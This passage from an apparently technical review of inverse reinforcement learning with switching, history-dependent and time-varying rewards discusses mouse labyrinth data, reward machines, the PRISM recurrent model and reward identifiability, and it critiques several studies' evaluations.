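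Ke and colleagues implemented the history by state augmentation. If the reward depends on the last L nodes, each sequence of L nodes becomes a state. Two steps of history on 127 nodes give 127², or 16,129, states, and Sheng and colleagues argue that this growth limits the method to short histories. In a maze, however, most of these sequences are impossible, because a mouse can only arrive from a neighbouring node. Counting just the sequences in which every node is next to the one before gives much smaller numbers:

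| Nodes in the history | All sequences | Sequences a moving mouse can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 16,129 | 252 |
| 3 | 2,048,383 | 626 |
| 4 | 260,144,641 | 1,488 |

In a maze like this one, therefore, only a careless implementation needs to process the full count. The computation needed is closer to the full count when an animal can jump between any two states. Ke and colleagues' runs took 15 to 30 minutes with two nodes of history on one graphics processor, and two to three hours with four nodes on another.

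They tested four versions of the model, with and without switching by location and with one or two nodes of history. The simplest version corresponds to Zhu and colleagues' method, and the one that adds only switching by location to the 2015 model. On a simulated 5×5 grid, the water reward was available once per visit, and the agent tended to switch to "home" after drinking and to "water" after going home. Both versions with switching by location divided the trajectories well, but only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. It still did reasonably well when the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data. As with dynamic IRL, the model that performed best matched the simulation.

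For the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues dropped the clustering and cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. These are far harder to divide than the earlier trips of about 20 steps, because a mouse may change its goal many times. They chose three modes, "water", "home" and "explore". A fourth slightly improved the fit to held-out data, but it mainly split exploration into two similar maps. The full version predicted held-out trajectories better than the three simpler ones, and its segments were longer. In the full version, visits to the port consistently came near the end of a water segment, while the simpler versions produced some water segments with no visit to the port.

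Using three or four nodes of history improved the predictions of behaviour further, but barely changed the segments. The improvement agrees with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that an exploring mouse's next move depends on its current location and roughly the three before it.

The history also changed the inferred reward at the port. In explore mode, arriving at the port was worth 0.7, staying there 0.4 and leaving 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues connect this with the 90-second wait. But a mouse at any dead end has to turn back eventually, so leaving might look rewarding even where there was never water. Comparing the port with the other 63 dead ends would show whether the wait matters.

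Their second data set came from mice in an empty arena with no explicit rewards. Software had divided the video into short behaviours called syllables, such as grooming, sniffing or running. The current syllable was the state and the next one was the action. The model found five modes in 159 sequences of 300 syllables. Letting switches between modes depend on the current syllable, the equivalent of location here, improved the predictions, but adding the previous syllable to the reward made them worse. Ke and colleagues take this to mean that the behaviour has no longer-term memory. They also suspect that they hid such memory by merging repeated syllables and dropping rare ones, in which case the result is weak evidence about the mice.

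The arena recordings included dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward, which allows a rare outside check on the inferred rewards. The correlations between inferred reward and dopamine in the five modes were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04, an average of 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which models the same experiment as one MDP, reports a correlation of around 0.3, so dividing the behaviour into modes did not clearly bring the rewards closer to dopamine overall. However, the two studies prepared the data differently, and dopamine does not have to track reward equally well in every mode.

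### Rewards built from behavioural motifs

Several of the same researchers then questioned whether behaviour divides into modes at all. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, note that a mouse can groom while turning, which a single label cannot describe. Their model combines several *motifs*, which are features of states and actions that it learns from how actions change the state:

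P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) q(s′).

Here φ(s, a) is the list of motif values for an action, μ(s′) is a matching list for the next state, and q(s′) is how common that state is. The model assumes that the reward is also a weighted sum of motifs, φ(s, a) · w. An action affects the future only through the state it leads to, which the motifs already describe, so the Q-value is a weighted sum of the same motifs, φ(s, a) · u. The weights are related by

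u = w + γ Σ V(s′) μ(s′) q(s′), with the sum over next states.

Inference therefore takes little computation. The algorithm first finds the u that makes the observed actions most likely, which requires no planning. It then computes V from the fitted Q-values and subtracts the last term to get the reward weights w. Both sets of weights can differ between tasks or change over time.

The recovered rewards correlated at 0.96 with the true ones on a simulated 3×3 grid with nine tasks, one for each target cell. Wang and colleagues used 64 motifs, although nine would be enough to record which cell each move leads to. The test therefore confirms that the calculation works, but not that a few motifs can summarise complex behaviour.

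In the labyrinth, they kept the weights constant over time. They used switching SWIRL to divide the trajectories into water, home and explore modes, then inferred one reward for each. Because the true rewards were unknown, they treated rewards inferred from the same segments as the truth. They also made an idealised map with a reward only at the port in water mode, only at home in home mode, and a small reward everywhere in explore mode. The recovered rewards and the supposed truth each had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map. This agreement is modest and doesn't independently support the three modes, because the method started from them.

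The weights did drift in a third test, on the positions of eight body parts in freely moving mice. A classifier predicted human labels for the behaviour more accurately from the motif weights than from the output of three rival methods. In drawings by monkeys, 87% of the strokes in unfamiliar figures closely matched groups of strokes that the model had found in familiar ones. The model recovered no rewards in either test, because the last step of the calculation is practical only when the states are discrete. The model can in principle infer a drifting reward, but Wang and colleagues demonstrated drift only in how the animals moved.

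### What supports the labels

"Water" is the best-supported label. None of the methods was given the port's location, yet each inferred a high reward there for thirsty mice. The sated mice serve as a control because they were in the same maze but were not thirsty and got no water from the port. For them, dynamic IRL gave the port about the same reward as an average node. The high reward for thirsty mice therefore comes from the water, not the shape of the maze.

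"Home" is less certain because switching SWIRL places the home reward at the central junction, not in the cage. Every route out of the maze passes through this junction, as does every route from one half to the other. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that mice sometimes passed it on the way elsewhere. They also count some home segments that stop one junction short as valid, which is their own interpretation.

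Calling the mice "tired" goes well beyond the evidence. The thirsty mice had food in the cage, so they may have gone back to eat. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage, which would be unexpected if they were tired. They also found that the chance of leaving the maze stayed about the same throughout a visit, whereas growing fatigue should have increased it.

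"Explore" may not describe a reward at all, since a reward map can describe behaviour without being its cause. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a walker with four turning habits, such as a preference for going forward over turning back. It had no goals and no map of the maze, but it searched about 87% as efficiently as the mice. It also explained half of the variation in how often the sated mice visited different dead ends.

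### Drift or discrete switching

Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in steps rather than gradually, because their method predicted the labyrinth trips better than dynamic IRL did. Their method also had a lower BIC whenever it used more than one intention, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the advantage. They add that mice making perceptual decisions alternated between discrete strategies in an earlier study, also led by Ashwood.

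But besides changing the reward differently, the two methods differ in whether they reward actions or nodes and in the algorithms they use to find the rewards. In the simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method was already ahead when both methods had a single intention and so had nothing to switch between.

The shared weight curve is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose every mouse switches abruptly from water to home, at times spread evenly between four and eight seconds into the trip. The best single curve for all of them rises gradually because more mice have switched as time passes, although no mouse ever had a mixed goal. A smooth curve from dynamic IRL is therefore compatible with abrupt switching in every trip. Averaging has the same effect in Zhu and colleagues' results, where the probability of "thirsty" declines gradually across trips even though their model allows only jumps.

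The shared curve also hurts dynamic IRL's results, so they understate how well a model with drifting weights could do. Zhu and colleagues raised σ from 0.01 to 10 so that the weights could change faster, but found little improvement. A larger σ lets the curve jump, but only at the same moment in every trip, while their simulated expert switched whenever it hit a barrier. Their comparison shows that the timing of changes differs between trips, but not that each change is sudden.

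Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that mice leave the maze at a steady rate fits a random switch better than a slowly growing wish to go home. It isn't conclusive, because pooling mice with different habits can hide a rise in each mouse's leaving rate. The motif model's results also tend to support separate goals in the labyrinth, where most motifs mattered mainly for one of the three modes. This evidence is weak too, because Wang and colleagues had divided the data into modes beforehand. Their better argument for gradual change concerns posture and movement, but an animal can change posture smoothly while its goal changes all at once.

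A fairer test would give both models the same kind of reward and let the drifting weights follow a separate path in each trajectory. The 238 long trajectories would suit this test because they contain many changes of goal at irregular times. Sheng and colleagues' recurrent model raised the held-out score on these data from −0.73 to −0.65, but neither they nor Ke and colleagues included a drifting reward in their comparisons.

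## Learning what triggers a change of reward, from 2024

Suppose someone gives up on a puzzle at the third failed attempt, however long the pauses between attempts. The switching models used for animal behaviour cannot represent this rule. In a Markov chain, the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention and, in some versions, the current place. Setting that chance to one third at every failure gives the right average number of attempts, but the switch happens at the third failure only 15% of the time and at the first 33% of the time. A history window would have to include all three failures. If they are 20 steps apart, the window must cover 41 steps, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* used at most four.

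Researchers have since tried two kinds of longer memory: a small automaton whose rules a person can read, and a neural network.

### Reward machines

A reward machine has a few possible conditions, called nodes, and a table that gives the next node for every event. The events are labels on the states of the environment, such as "coffee" or "barrier". A second table gives the reward for each combination of node and label. The current node is all the machine retains of the past. Four nodes are enough for the puzzle:

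| Node | Next node after a failure | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | One failure | Solving the puzzle |
| One failure | Two failures | Solving the puzzle |
| Two failures | Given up | Solving the puzzle |
| Given up | Given up | Going home |

On a 25-cell grid, pairing each cell with each of the four nodes gives an ordinary MDP with 100 states. This is state augmentation again, except that an algorithm can learn what to remember. The progress record in windowed SWIRL is a simple case where the nodes form a line. The expert plans over the pairs, so it foresees how its reward will change, and after two failures it might take a longer route to avoid a third. Most of the switching models rule out this foresight.

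Designers originally wrote reward machines by hand to specify tasks. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that an agent can learn one from experience, but a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards as it acts, while the demonstrations used in IRL don't include them.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) inferred reward machines from behaviour alone. The method takes the environment's dynamics, the labels, the number of nodes and the possible reward values as given, and infers the machine's transition and reward tables. Any candidate machine maps each recorded sequence of labels to a single node, so the demonstration becomes a set of state-action pairs in the enlarged MDP, and the Boltzmann policy gives its likelihood. The prior favours machines that mostly stay in the same node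 and give zero reward.

The hard part is the search. Three nodes, four labels and two possible rewards allow 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, ways to fill in the tables. Nor can one average over the posterior, since there is nothing halfway between "go to node 1" and "go to node 2". Topper and colleagues look for the single best machine by simulated annealing. Each step changes some entries of the tables at random, solves the enlarged MDP, and accepts the new machine with probability

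min(1, (L(new) / L(old))^(1/T) × P(new) / P(old)),

where L is the likelihood, P the prior and T a "temperature" that falls during the search. Suppose the new machine is less likely than the old one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is easy to reach with thousands of recorded actions. At a temperature of 100,000, the search accepts it 99% of the time if the priors are equal. At 300, it accepts it 4% of the time. Early steps change many entries at once, because the researchers found that changing one at a time left the search stuck. Later steps change fewer, so that the search can settle in a promising region.

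They tried three gridworlds. In the recharging task, the expert had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and had to dry off with a towel first if it got wet. In the coffee task, it had to carry coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The last task had two coffee machines, and strong coffee was worth 2 on delivery and weak coffee 1. The last two columns give the average reward per episode:

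| Task | Nodes | Episodes × steps | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 × 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 × 100 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert's actions were noisy and the learner's were not.

The method inferred exactly the right machine only in the coffee task. In the recharging task, it failed to learn that charging while wet earns nothing, because the expert hardly ever did it. In the task with two coffees, stepping on a decoration while holding strong coffee should end the episode, but the inferred machine moves to the state for holding weak coffee. Neither mistake lowered the score, because the learner's best route avoided both situations. A learner that started out wet would have gone straight to the charger and earned nothing. Each score is the best of three searches,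 all given the right number of nodes. Topper and colleagues did not run the one comparable earlier method because it would have taken weeks or months.

### From guesses to logical constraints

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) replaced the random search with logic. If an expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. They call such a pair of histories a *negative example*. The crossing walk on the nine-cell grid (D, E, F, C, B, E, H) contains one, because the expert moves right from E before visiting C and down from E afterwards. A machine therefore needs at least two nodes to explain the walk.

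The algorithm turns every negative example into a constraint and passes the constraints to a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy logical conditions. The algorithm tries one node, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards.

With a known set of labels, the method provably finds a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, provided it has the expert's action probabilities after every label sequence up to a certain length. That length is the number of states times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. This is enough because running the true and inferred machines side by side gives only that many combinations of a state and two nodes, one from each machine. Any longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the repeats changes neither machine's final node. So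 any disagreement between the machines also appears in some shorter history.

For 16 states and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps, but much shorter sequences were enough in practice. In a 4×4 grid where the expert patrols four rooms in order, sequences of six labels left six solutions, all the true machine with its nodes renamed. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the length needed to nine, which was also enough for a block-stacking task with 60 states. In a variation with a forbidden arrangement of blocks, though, more than 1,000 machines with four nodes fitted. The true machine gives a reward of 1 forever after success and 0 forever after a mistake, but an expert with a constant reward acts at random, so its behaviour is the same in both cases.

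Knowing the exact probabilities is a strong assumption. Two finite samples from the same node will nearly always show slightly different frequencies, so a method that treats any difference as proof of separate nodes would keep adding nodes. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extended the results to demonstrations and added tests on a robot arm with continuous states and on real data from mice.

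Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) then removed the need for labels. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the solver infers which cells share a label while it builds the reward machine. The title mentions only state trajectories, but the method also needs the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of cells. It was not given rewards or nodes either.

The researchers used 4×4 grids again. One task was to go back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells, and the other was the patrol of four rooms. With histories of nine steps, the solver recovered both the machine and the grouping of cells, apart from their names. But the patrol task produced 414 million negative examples, nearly 25 gigabytes of data, so the researchers gave the solver only a sample of them. It still ran for about two hours.

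To reduce this, the algorithm can choose which histories to ask about. It starts from short histories, collects machines that still fit, and looks for two longer histories that about half of those machines send to the same node. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, that half is wrong. If the expert acts the same way, no machines are ruled out, because two nodes can share a policy. On the patrol task, this method reached the true solution in 29 of 30 trials with histories of 13 steps. It used 0.15 gigabytes for the negative examples and took about half as long. Random questions left an average of 378 candidates.

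Such questions are easy to put to a simulated expert, but with a mouse, each answer would require many repetitions of a particular 13-step path. This kind of machine also has a limitation that more data would not remove. Its next node follows with certainty from the label, so it cannot represent a person whose probability of giving up rises with each failure.

### A neural network as the memory

PRISM, by Sheng and colleagues, keeps the discrete intentions of the animal models and uses a recurrent neural network to estimate how likely each one is. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that summarizes the sequence so far. There is no preset limit on how far back this summary can reach.

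The network turns each step of a trajectory into 128 numbers, updates its hidden state, and outputs K weights that add up to 1, one for each intention. Each intention has its own reward and Boltzmann policy. PRISM then fits everything with a form of EM:

1. For every step i, compute the probability that intention k was in force, wᵢₖ = fₖ(φᵢ) πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ fⱼ(φᵢ) πⱼ(aᵢ | sᵢ), with the sum over all intentions j. Here fₖ(φᵢ) is the network's weight for intention k after reading the input φᵢ, and πₖ is that intention's policy.
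2. Train the network to output weights close to these probabilities.
3. Refit each reward, counting every action in proportion to the probability that its intention was in force.
4. Repeat until the results settle.

Suppose the network gives "water" a weight of 0.7 and "home" 0.3, and the mouse makes a turn that has probability 0.2 under the water policy and 0.8 under the home policy. Multiplying each weight by the turn's probability gives 0.14 for "water" and 0.24 for "home". Dividing 0.24 by their sum, 0.38, raises the probability of "home" from 0.3 to 0.63.

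The second and third steps can run separately because EM maximises a quantity containing log(fₖ × πₖ), which equals log fₖ + log πₖ. The network's parameters appear only in the first term, and each reward appears only in its own policy's part of the second term. Sheng and colleagues prove that this split is exact, much as it was in the 2015 model with place-dependent switches.

The method learns the rewards with the same solver as Zhu and colleagues, but with weighted counts. If the left turns at a junction have a total "water" weight of 8 and the right turns have 2, the solver treats left as four times as likely as right under the water reward. In the labyrinth, the whole fit took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

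Each step's probabilities depend only on the network's output and the action at that step. They therefore take little computation, but later moves can't correct an earlier label, as they can in a hidden Markov model. PRISM can label the ambiguous first move of the crossing correctly only if the network has learned from other demonstrations that such walks start by heading for C.

These formulas let the weights jump back and forth between steps, so Sheng and colleagues include two optional penalties in the network's training loss. One grows with the absolute change in the weights between consecutive steps, and the other with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They used the penalties only for the labyrinth, with strengths of 2.22 and 1.48. There, an abrupt jump from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 adds about 4.4 to the loss, and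 matching the new intention subtracts about 1.8 per step. Switching to another intention and back therefore lowers the loss only if the switch lasts at least about five steps, so some of the smoothness of the labyrinth segments comes from the penalties.

### A hidden frustration counter

The first test was a simulation with a known trigger. An expert on a 5×5 grid heads for the far corner, and a hidden counter rises by one each time the expert encounters a barrier. The chance of giving up and returning to the origin is 15% times the counter, up to 90%. The counter returns to zero after a switch. Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories, then repeatedly fitted the models to four fifths of the trajectories and tested the models on the rest.

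PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood, with Zhu and colleagues' Markov chain close behind. The recovered rewards give a more mixed picture. The table shows the error in value under the true rewards, so lower is better:

| Method | Goal policy | Give-up policy |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Markov chain, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Same reward solver, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |
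| Maximum causal entropy IRL, one reward | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, one reward | 6.61 | 6.76 |

In Sheng and colleagues' table, a single reward had lower error than PRISM on the goal policy, although they write that PRISM had the lowest error for both policies. PRISM did have the lowest error on the give-up policy, but it was only 17% lower than that of the single reward from the same solver, so none of the methods recovered this policy well.

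The comparison also leaves out the natural baselines, Nguyen and colleagues' model and switching SWIRL. The frustration depends on barriers, which are locations, and PRISM's network has the expert's location as an input. Zhu and colleagues' chain doesn't use location to predict a switch, but the two omitted models do. Including either would have shown how much of the improvement comes from remembering several barriers and how much from detecting the latest one.

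Sheng and colleagues plot one trajectory as evidence that PRISM learned the counter. In it, the probability of "give up" rises sharply after repeated encounters. But this is the probability from step 1, which already takes the expert's move into account. An expert that has given up walks the other way, so the probability would also rise in a model with no memory of earlier barriers. Averaging the network's weights just before the turn, over many trajectories with the same count, would be a much better test of whether it had learned the trigger.

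### The labyrinth, and an action on both sides

For the mice, Sheng and colleagues fitted a model with three intentions to the 238 trajectories of 500 steps from Rosenberg and colleagues' thirsty animals. The rewards again looked like water, home and exploration. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood per step was −0.65, against −0.73 for switching SWIRL, which means PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52% and switching SWIRL gave it 48%.

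Part of the gap may come from the choice of baseline. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM with the version of switching SWIRL that uses two nodes of history, although switching SWIRL had predicted the mice's behavior better with three or four.

There is a more serious problem. In the grid and the labyrinth, the network's input at step t is the pair (sₜ, aₜ), so it includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. For labelling a finished recording this is harmless in principle, since the action is evidence about the intention. For measuring prediction it matters a great deal. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the held-out score and mention no step that removes the current action at test time. If they computed the score with the model as they describe it, it is

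log Σ fₖ(sₜ, aₜ, earlier steps) πₖ(aₜ | sₜ), with the sum over intentions k,

and this isn't the log-probability of a prediction.

Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has two intentions, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes right 90% of the time. Without seeing the turn first, no model can do better on average than giving each direction a probability of 0.5, for a log-probability score of −0.69. But a network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching intention. It then gives 0.9 to whichever turn happened and scores −0.11. The probabilities of left and right should add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.8, and the model has learned nothing about when the mouse turns each way.

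Training moves the network in this direction. Suppose an action has probability 0.6 under one intention and 0.3 under another, and the network starts with equal weights. Step 1 gives the better-fitting intention a probability of 0.67. If the network learns to output 0.67 whenever it sees that action in that state, the next round counts the same action again and raises the probability to 0.80, and the round after that raises it to 0.89. The EM objective still splits algebraically, but it is no longer the likelihood of the actions.

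A very small effect of this kind would explain the labyrinth result. If the scores of the possible moves added up to 1.08 on average instead of 1, that alone would turn −0.73 into −0.65.

The scores for different numbers of intentions are what one would expect from such a leak, though they don't prove it:

| Intentions | Labyrinth | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
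| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Each added intention gives the network another policy to match to the action it has just seen. Sheng and colleagues describe the score in the labyrinth as reaching a plateau at four intentions, but it keeps rising after that, more slowly. Scores on training and test data are almost the same, which rules out ordinary overfitting. A leak is still possible, because choosing the intention that fits the action just seen works equally well on new recordings.

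Including the action in the input doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the recurrent network with a Transformer, a network that can use all parts of a sequence at once, and gave it the same inputs. With three intentions in the labyrinth, it scored −0.87, the same as a single reward. The smoothness penalties should also have limited the effect of including the action in the labyrinth, since they discourage changing the weights with every move.

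The difference between −0.65 and −0.73 is not good evidence that PRISM predicts mouse behavior better than switching SWIRL, though PRISM may well be better. Retraining the network with the previous action in place of the current one would settle the question. An easier check is to compute the score for every possible action at each step and divide each score by their total, which gives the correct 0.5 in the random-mouse example.

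The reward maps and segments don't depend on how the score is computed. They agree with the three modes that switching SWIRL found, and the segment boundaries line up with visits to the port and cage. PRISM's memory is flexible enough to represent a trigger for the mice, but nobody has yet identified what in a mouse's history makes the network switch. Sheng and colleagues do not report it, though they could have found out by, for example, changing the recorded time since the last drink and checking how the weights changed.

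### Phases of robot manipulation

The last test used BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm to handle objects. PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions, so Sheng and colleagues ran each camera image through DINOv2, an existing image-recognition network, and sorted the results into 2,048 clusters of similar images. They also sorted the arm's movement commands into 32 clusters. An average demonstration passes through only about eight of the 2,048 states and spends around seven steps in each. Another image network, SigLIP2, more often put visibly different images into the same cluster and led to lower scores.

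With four intentions, the typical score for the recorded action corresponds to a probability of 31%, up from 8% with a single reward. The network's inputs again include the current action, and no smoothness penalties constrained the network, so these figures have the same problem as those for the labyrinth. The score was still rising at six intentions, but Sheng and colleagues showed four because with five or more the segments became too short to name.

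They called the four intentions "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The evidence is a set of example recordings with each image coloured by its label, and the boundaries look sharp and similar across different objects and rooms. PRISM's segments are coherent without any penalties, which counts in its favour. But unlike Willibald and Lee's smaller robot test, this one had no independent labels for measuring PRISM's accuracy and no comparison with another method on the same data.

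A comparison with a simple program that only sorts commands into four groups would have been especially useful. The commands PRISM reads include opening and closing the gripper, so such a program might also find "grasp" and "idle". If it did about as well as PRISM, the phases would be types of movement, and the rewards would add little.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that their results show discrete switching of intentions in both biological and artificial agents. But human operators controlled the arm throughout these recordings, so any intentions PRISM found belong to the operators. PRISM also assumes a fixed set of discrete rewards, so it would have divided the recordings among four of them even if the operators' goals had changed gradually.

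## What local rewards can and cannot identify

A model with enough local rewards can fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence that the expert had those rewards. In the extreme case, the reward can change at every step.

### A reward that explains everything

An *entropy-regularized* expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, except that its Q-values also count the bonuses it will collect later. If vₜ(s) is the value of state s at step t, the definition of this policy rearranges to

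rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the formula also works in reverse. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even one that varies over time, can be paired with any values v that match the final reward after the last step. For each such pair, the formula gives exactly one time-varying reward that makes the policy optimal with those values.

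The simplest choice is to set every v to zero, which makes the reward for each action its log-probability. At the last step, the Q-values equal the rewards, so their exponentials are the action probabilities. These add up to 1, so the value of the state, which is the log of their sum, is zero. The Q-values at the step before therefore also equal the rewards, and the same calculation applies there and at every earlier step.

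In the crossing walk on the nine-cell grid (D, E, F, C, B, E, H), suppose the expert goes right from E with probability 0.9 on the first visit and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.025. A reward of −0.11 for going right and −3.69 for every other action explains this exactly. On the second visit, going down gets the −0.11 instead. These rewards are just the logarithms of the action probabilities, so they reproduce both visits without depending on C or H. With a wall between E and F, these rewards would give the expert no reason to look for another way to C.

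Over six steps, a time-varying reward on this grid has 270 values, one for each action in each cell at each step. The policy has only 216 independent probabilities, so 54 values remain free however many demonstrations we collect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and notes that behaviour also does not determine the rewards in situations the expert never encounters.

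In a task of limited length, a reward that stays fixed is much easier to identify, because the same reward must fit the expert's behavior with six steps left and with one step left. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the exact policy at every step, together with a known final reward, determines such a reward up to a constant. On the nine-cell grid, an expert that starts in D can stay there or reach any cell within three moves, so a task of four steps is long enough to meet these conditions.

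Local rewards lie between these extremes. How much we can learn from them beyond the behaviour itself depends on how the method limits the reward's form or how often it can change. BNIRL, for example, chooses each local reward from a short list of subgoals instead of estimating 45 free values.

### The fewest switches that fit

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the time-varying reward with the fewest switches. They assume known dynamics and an entropy-regularized expert that knows the whole schedule of rewards in advance, unlike the experts in most switching models. Their algorithm works backwards:

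1. Find the longest stretch at the end of the task that a single fixed reward can explain. Checking any one stretch only requires solving linear equations, and the algorithm finds the longest by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points.
2. Place a switch where that stretch begins.
3. Repeat for the steps before it, until it reaches the start.

This solution's final stretch is the longest possible, so no other solution can have an earlier last switch. The same reasoning applies to each switch before it, counting back from the end, so no other solution has fewer switches.

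For the argument to hold, whether a fixed reward can explain a stretch must also not depend on the values of its final states under later rewards. This is true, but the published proof adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, so the reward is no longer fixed. If the final values change by D(s), adding D(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) D(s′) to the reward at every step of the stretch keeps the reward fixed and leaves the policy unchanged.

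Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 25-cell grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. The score for the segments is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random labels, averaged over ten rewards:

| Trajectories | Segment score | Switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

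The algorithm needs so much data because it estimates separate action probabilities for every cell at every step. If the visits are spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories provide 8,000 visits to each cell at each step. At the confidence level used in the test, the estimated log-probability of an action with probability 0.2 could be off by about 0.14. The rewards changed by only 0.05 to 0.2 on average at a switch, so this error could hide many of the changes. With 8 million trajectories, the error falls to 0.02.

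The labyrinth studies' models could work with only 238 long trajectories because they assumed that the same few policies recur throughout the recordings. With limited data, Shehab and colleagues' algorithm finds too few switches and never too many, so finding one switch is poor evidence that there was only one.

### Few reward maps, and a test of transfer

Shehab and colleagues also tried limiting the number of maps that make up the rewards. If the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same two maps, as in dynamic IRL, then a matrix with one column for each step's reward has rank 2, however often the weights change. A mouse that alternated between seeking water and seeking home at every step would switch rewards 49 times in 50 steps, but its rewards would need only two maps.

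Finding the matrix of lowest rank is hard, so the researchers minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), a standard substitute that can be minimised efficiently. This requires no assumption about how the weights change over time. In a simulation with a home map, a water map and drifting weights, the method recovered both maps more cleanly than dynamic IRL did. But dynamic IRL was given far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. The researchers also used the true maps to choose among equivalent descriptions of the result, which would be impossible with a real animal.

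They then tested whether the rewards still worked in a new environment. They learned the rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, then computed the best policies for those rewards in a grid with walls and in one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The score is the log-likelihood of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward, so higher is better:

| Policy in the new grid | Walls | Sticky cells |
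|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| From dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From a single fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the copied policy and the optimal one in the grid with walls, and 73% in the sticky grid. The other two inferred rewards did worse than copying when there were walls, so inferring a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer than copying.

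This evidence is unusually direct, but it does not cover segmentation, because Shehab and colleagues tested transfer only for the low-rank reward and not for the one with the fewest switches. The reward schedule also depends on the time step. If a wall delays a thirsty mouse, its reward changes to "home" at the usual step whether or not it has drunk.

Few researchers have tested local rewards in changed environments. The main tests are the windowed SWIRL ones, in which the rewards still worked after a change to a car's steering and, less well, after a change from straight cuts to curved ones.

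### Segments as separate experts

Observing several experts can also reduce the ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two experts with the same reward but different environment dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown value function. Because the reward is shared, the two formulas must agree for every state and action.

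On the nine-cell grid, this gives 45 equations for 18 unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of such a system is one less than the number of unknowns, so the rank here must be 17. The condition held on a 100-cell grid with two experts, one whose moves went in a random direction 20% of the time and one whose moves did so 40% of the time.

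The theorem requires experts that share a reward but act in different environments. Segments of a demonstration treated as separate experts don't meet this condition, because the environment stays the same and the reward changes. If each segment has a steady policy and an unrestricted reward, its behaviour leaves nine reward values free, so two segments leave 18 free values and ten leave 90.

The theorem can help only if the same local reward recurs under different conditions. For example, a mouse might seek water both before and after someone closes a corridor. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert with a fixed reward while its environment changes. But with local rewards, the analyst would also have to know that the two segments share a reward, which is one of the things segmentation is supposed to determine.

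Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts are observed. If the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather, an expert's actions cannot show whether the expert likes rain. Behaviour can still be predicted in some cases where the reward is ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues found that observing four experts in a windy grid, each with a different wind pattern, was enough to predict behaviour under other patterns, although it did not determine the reward.

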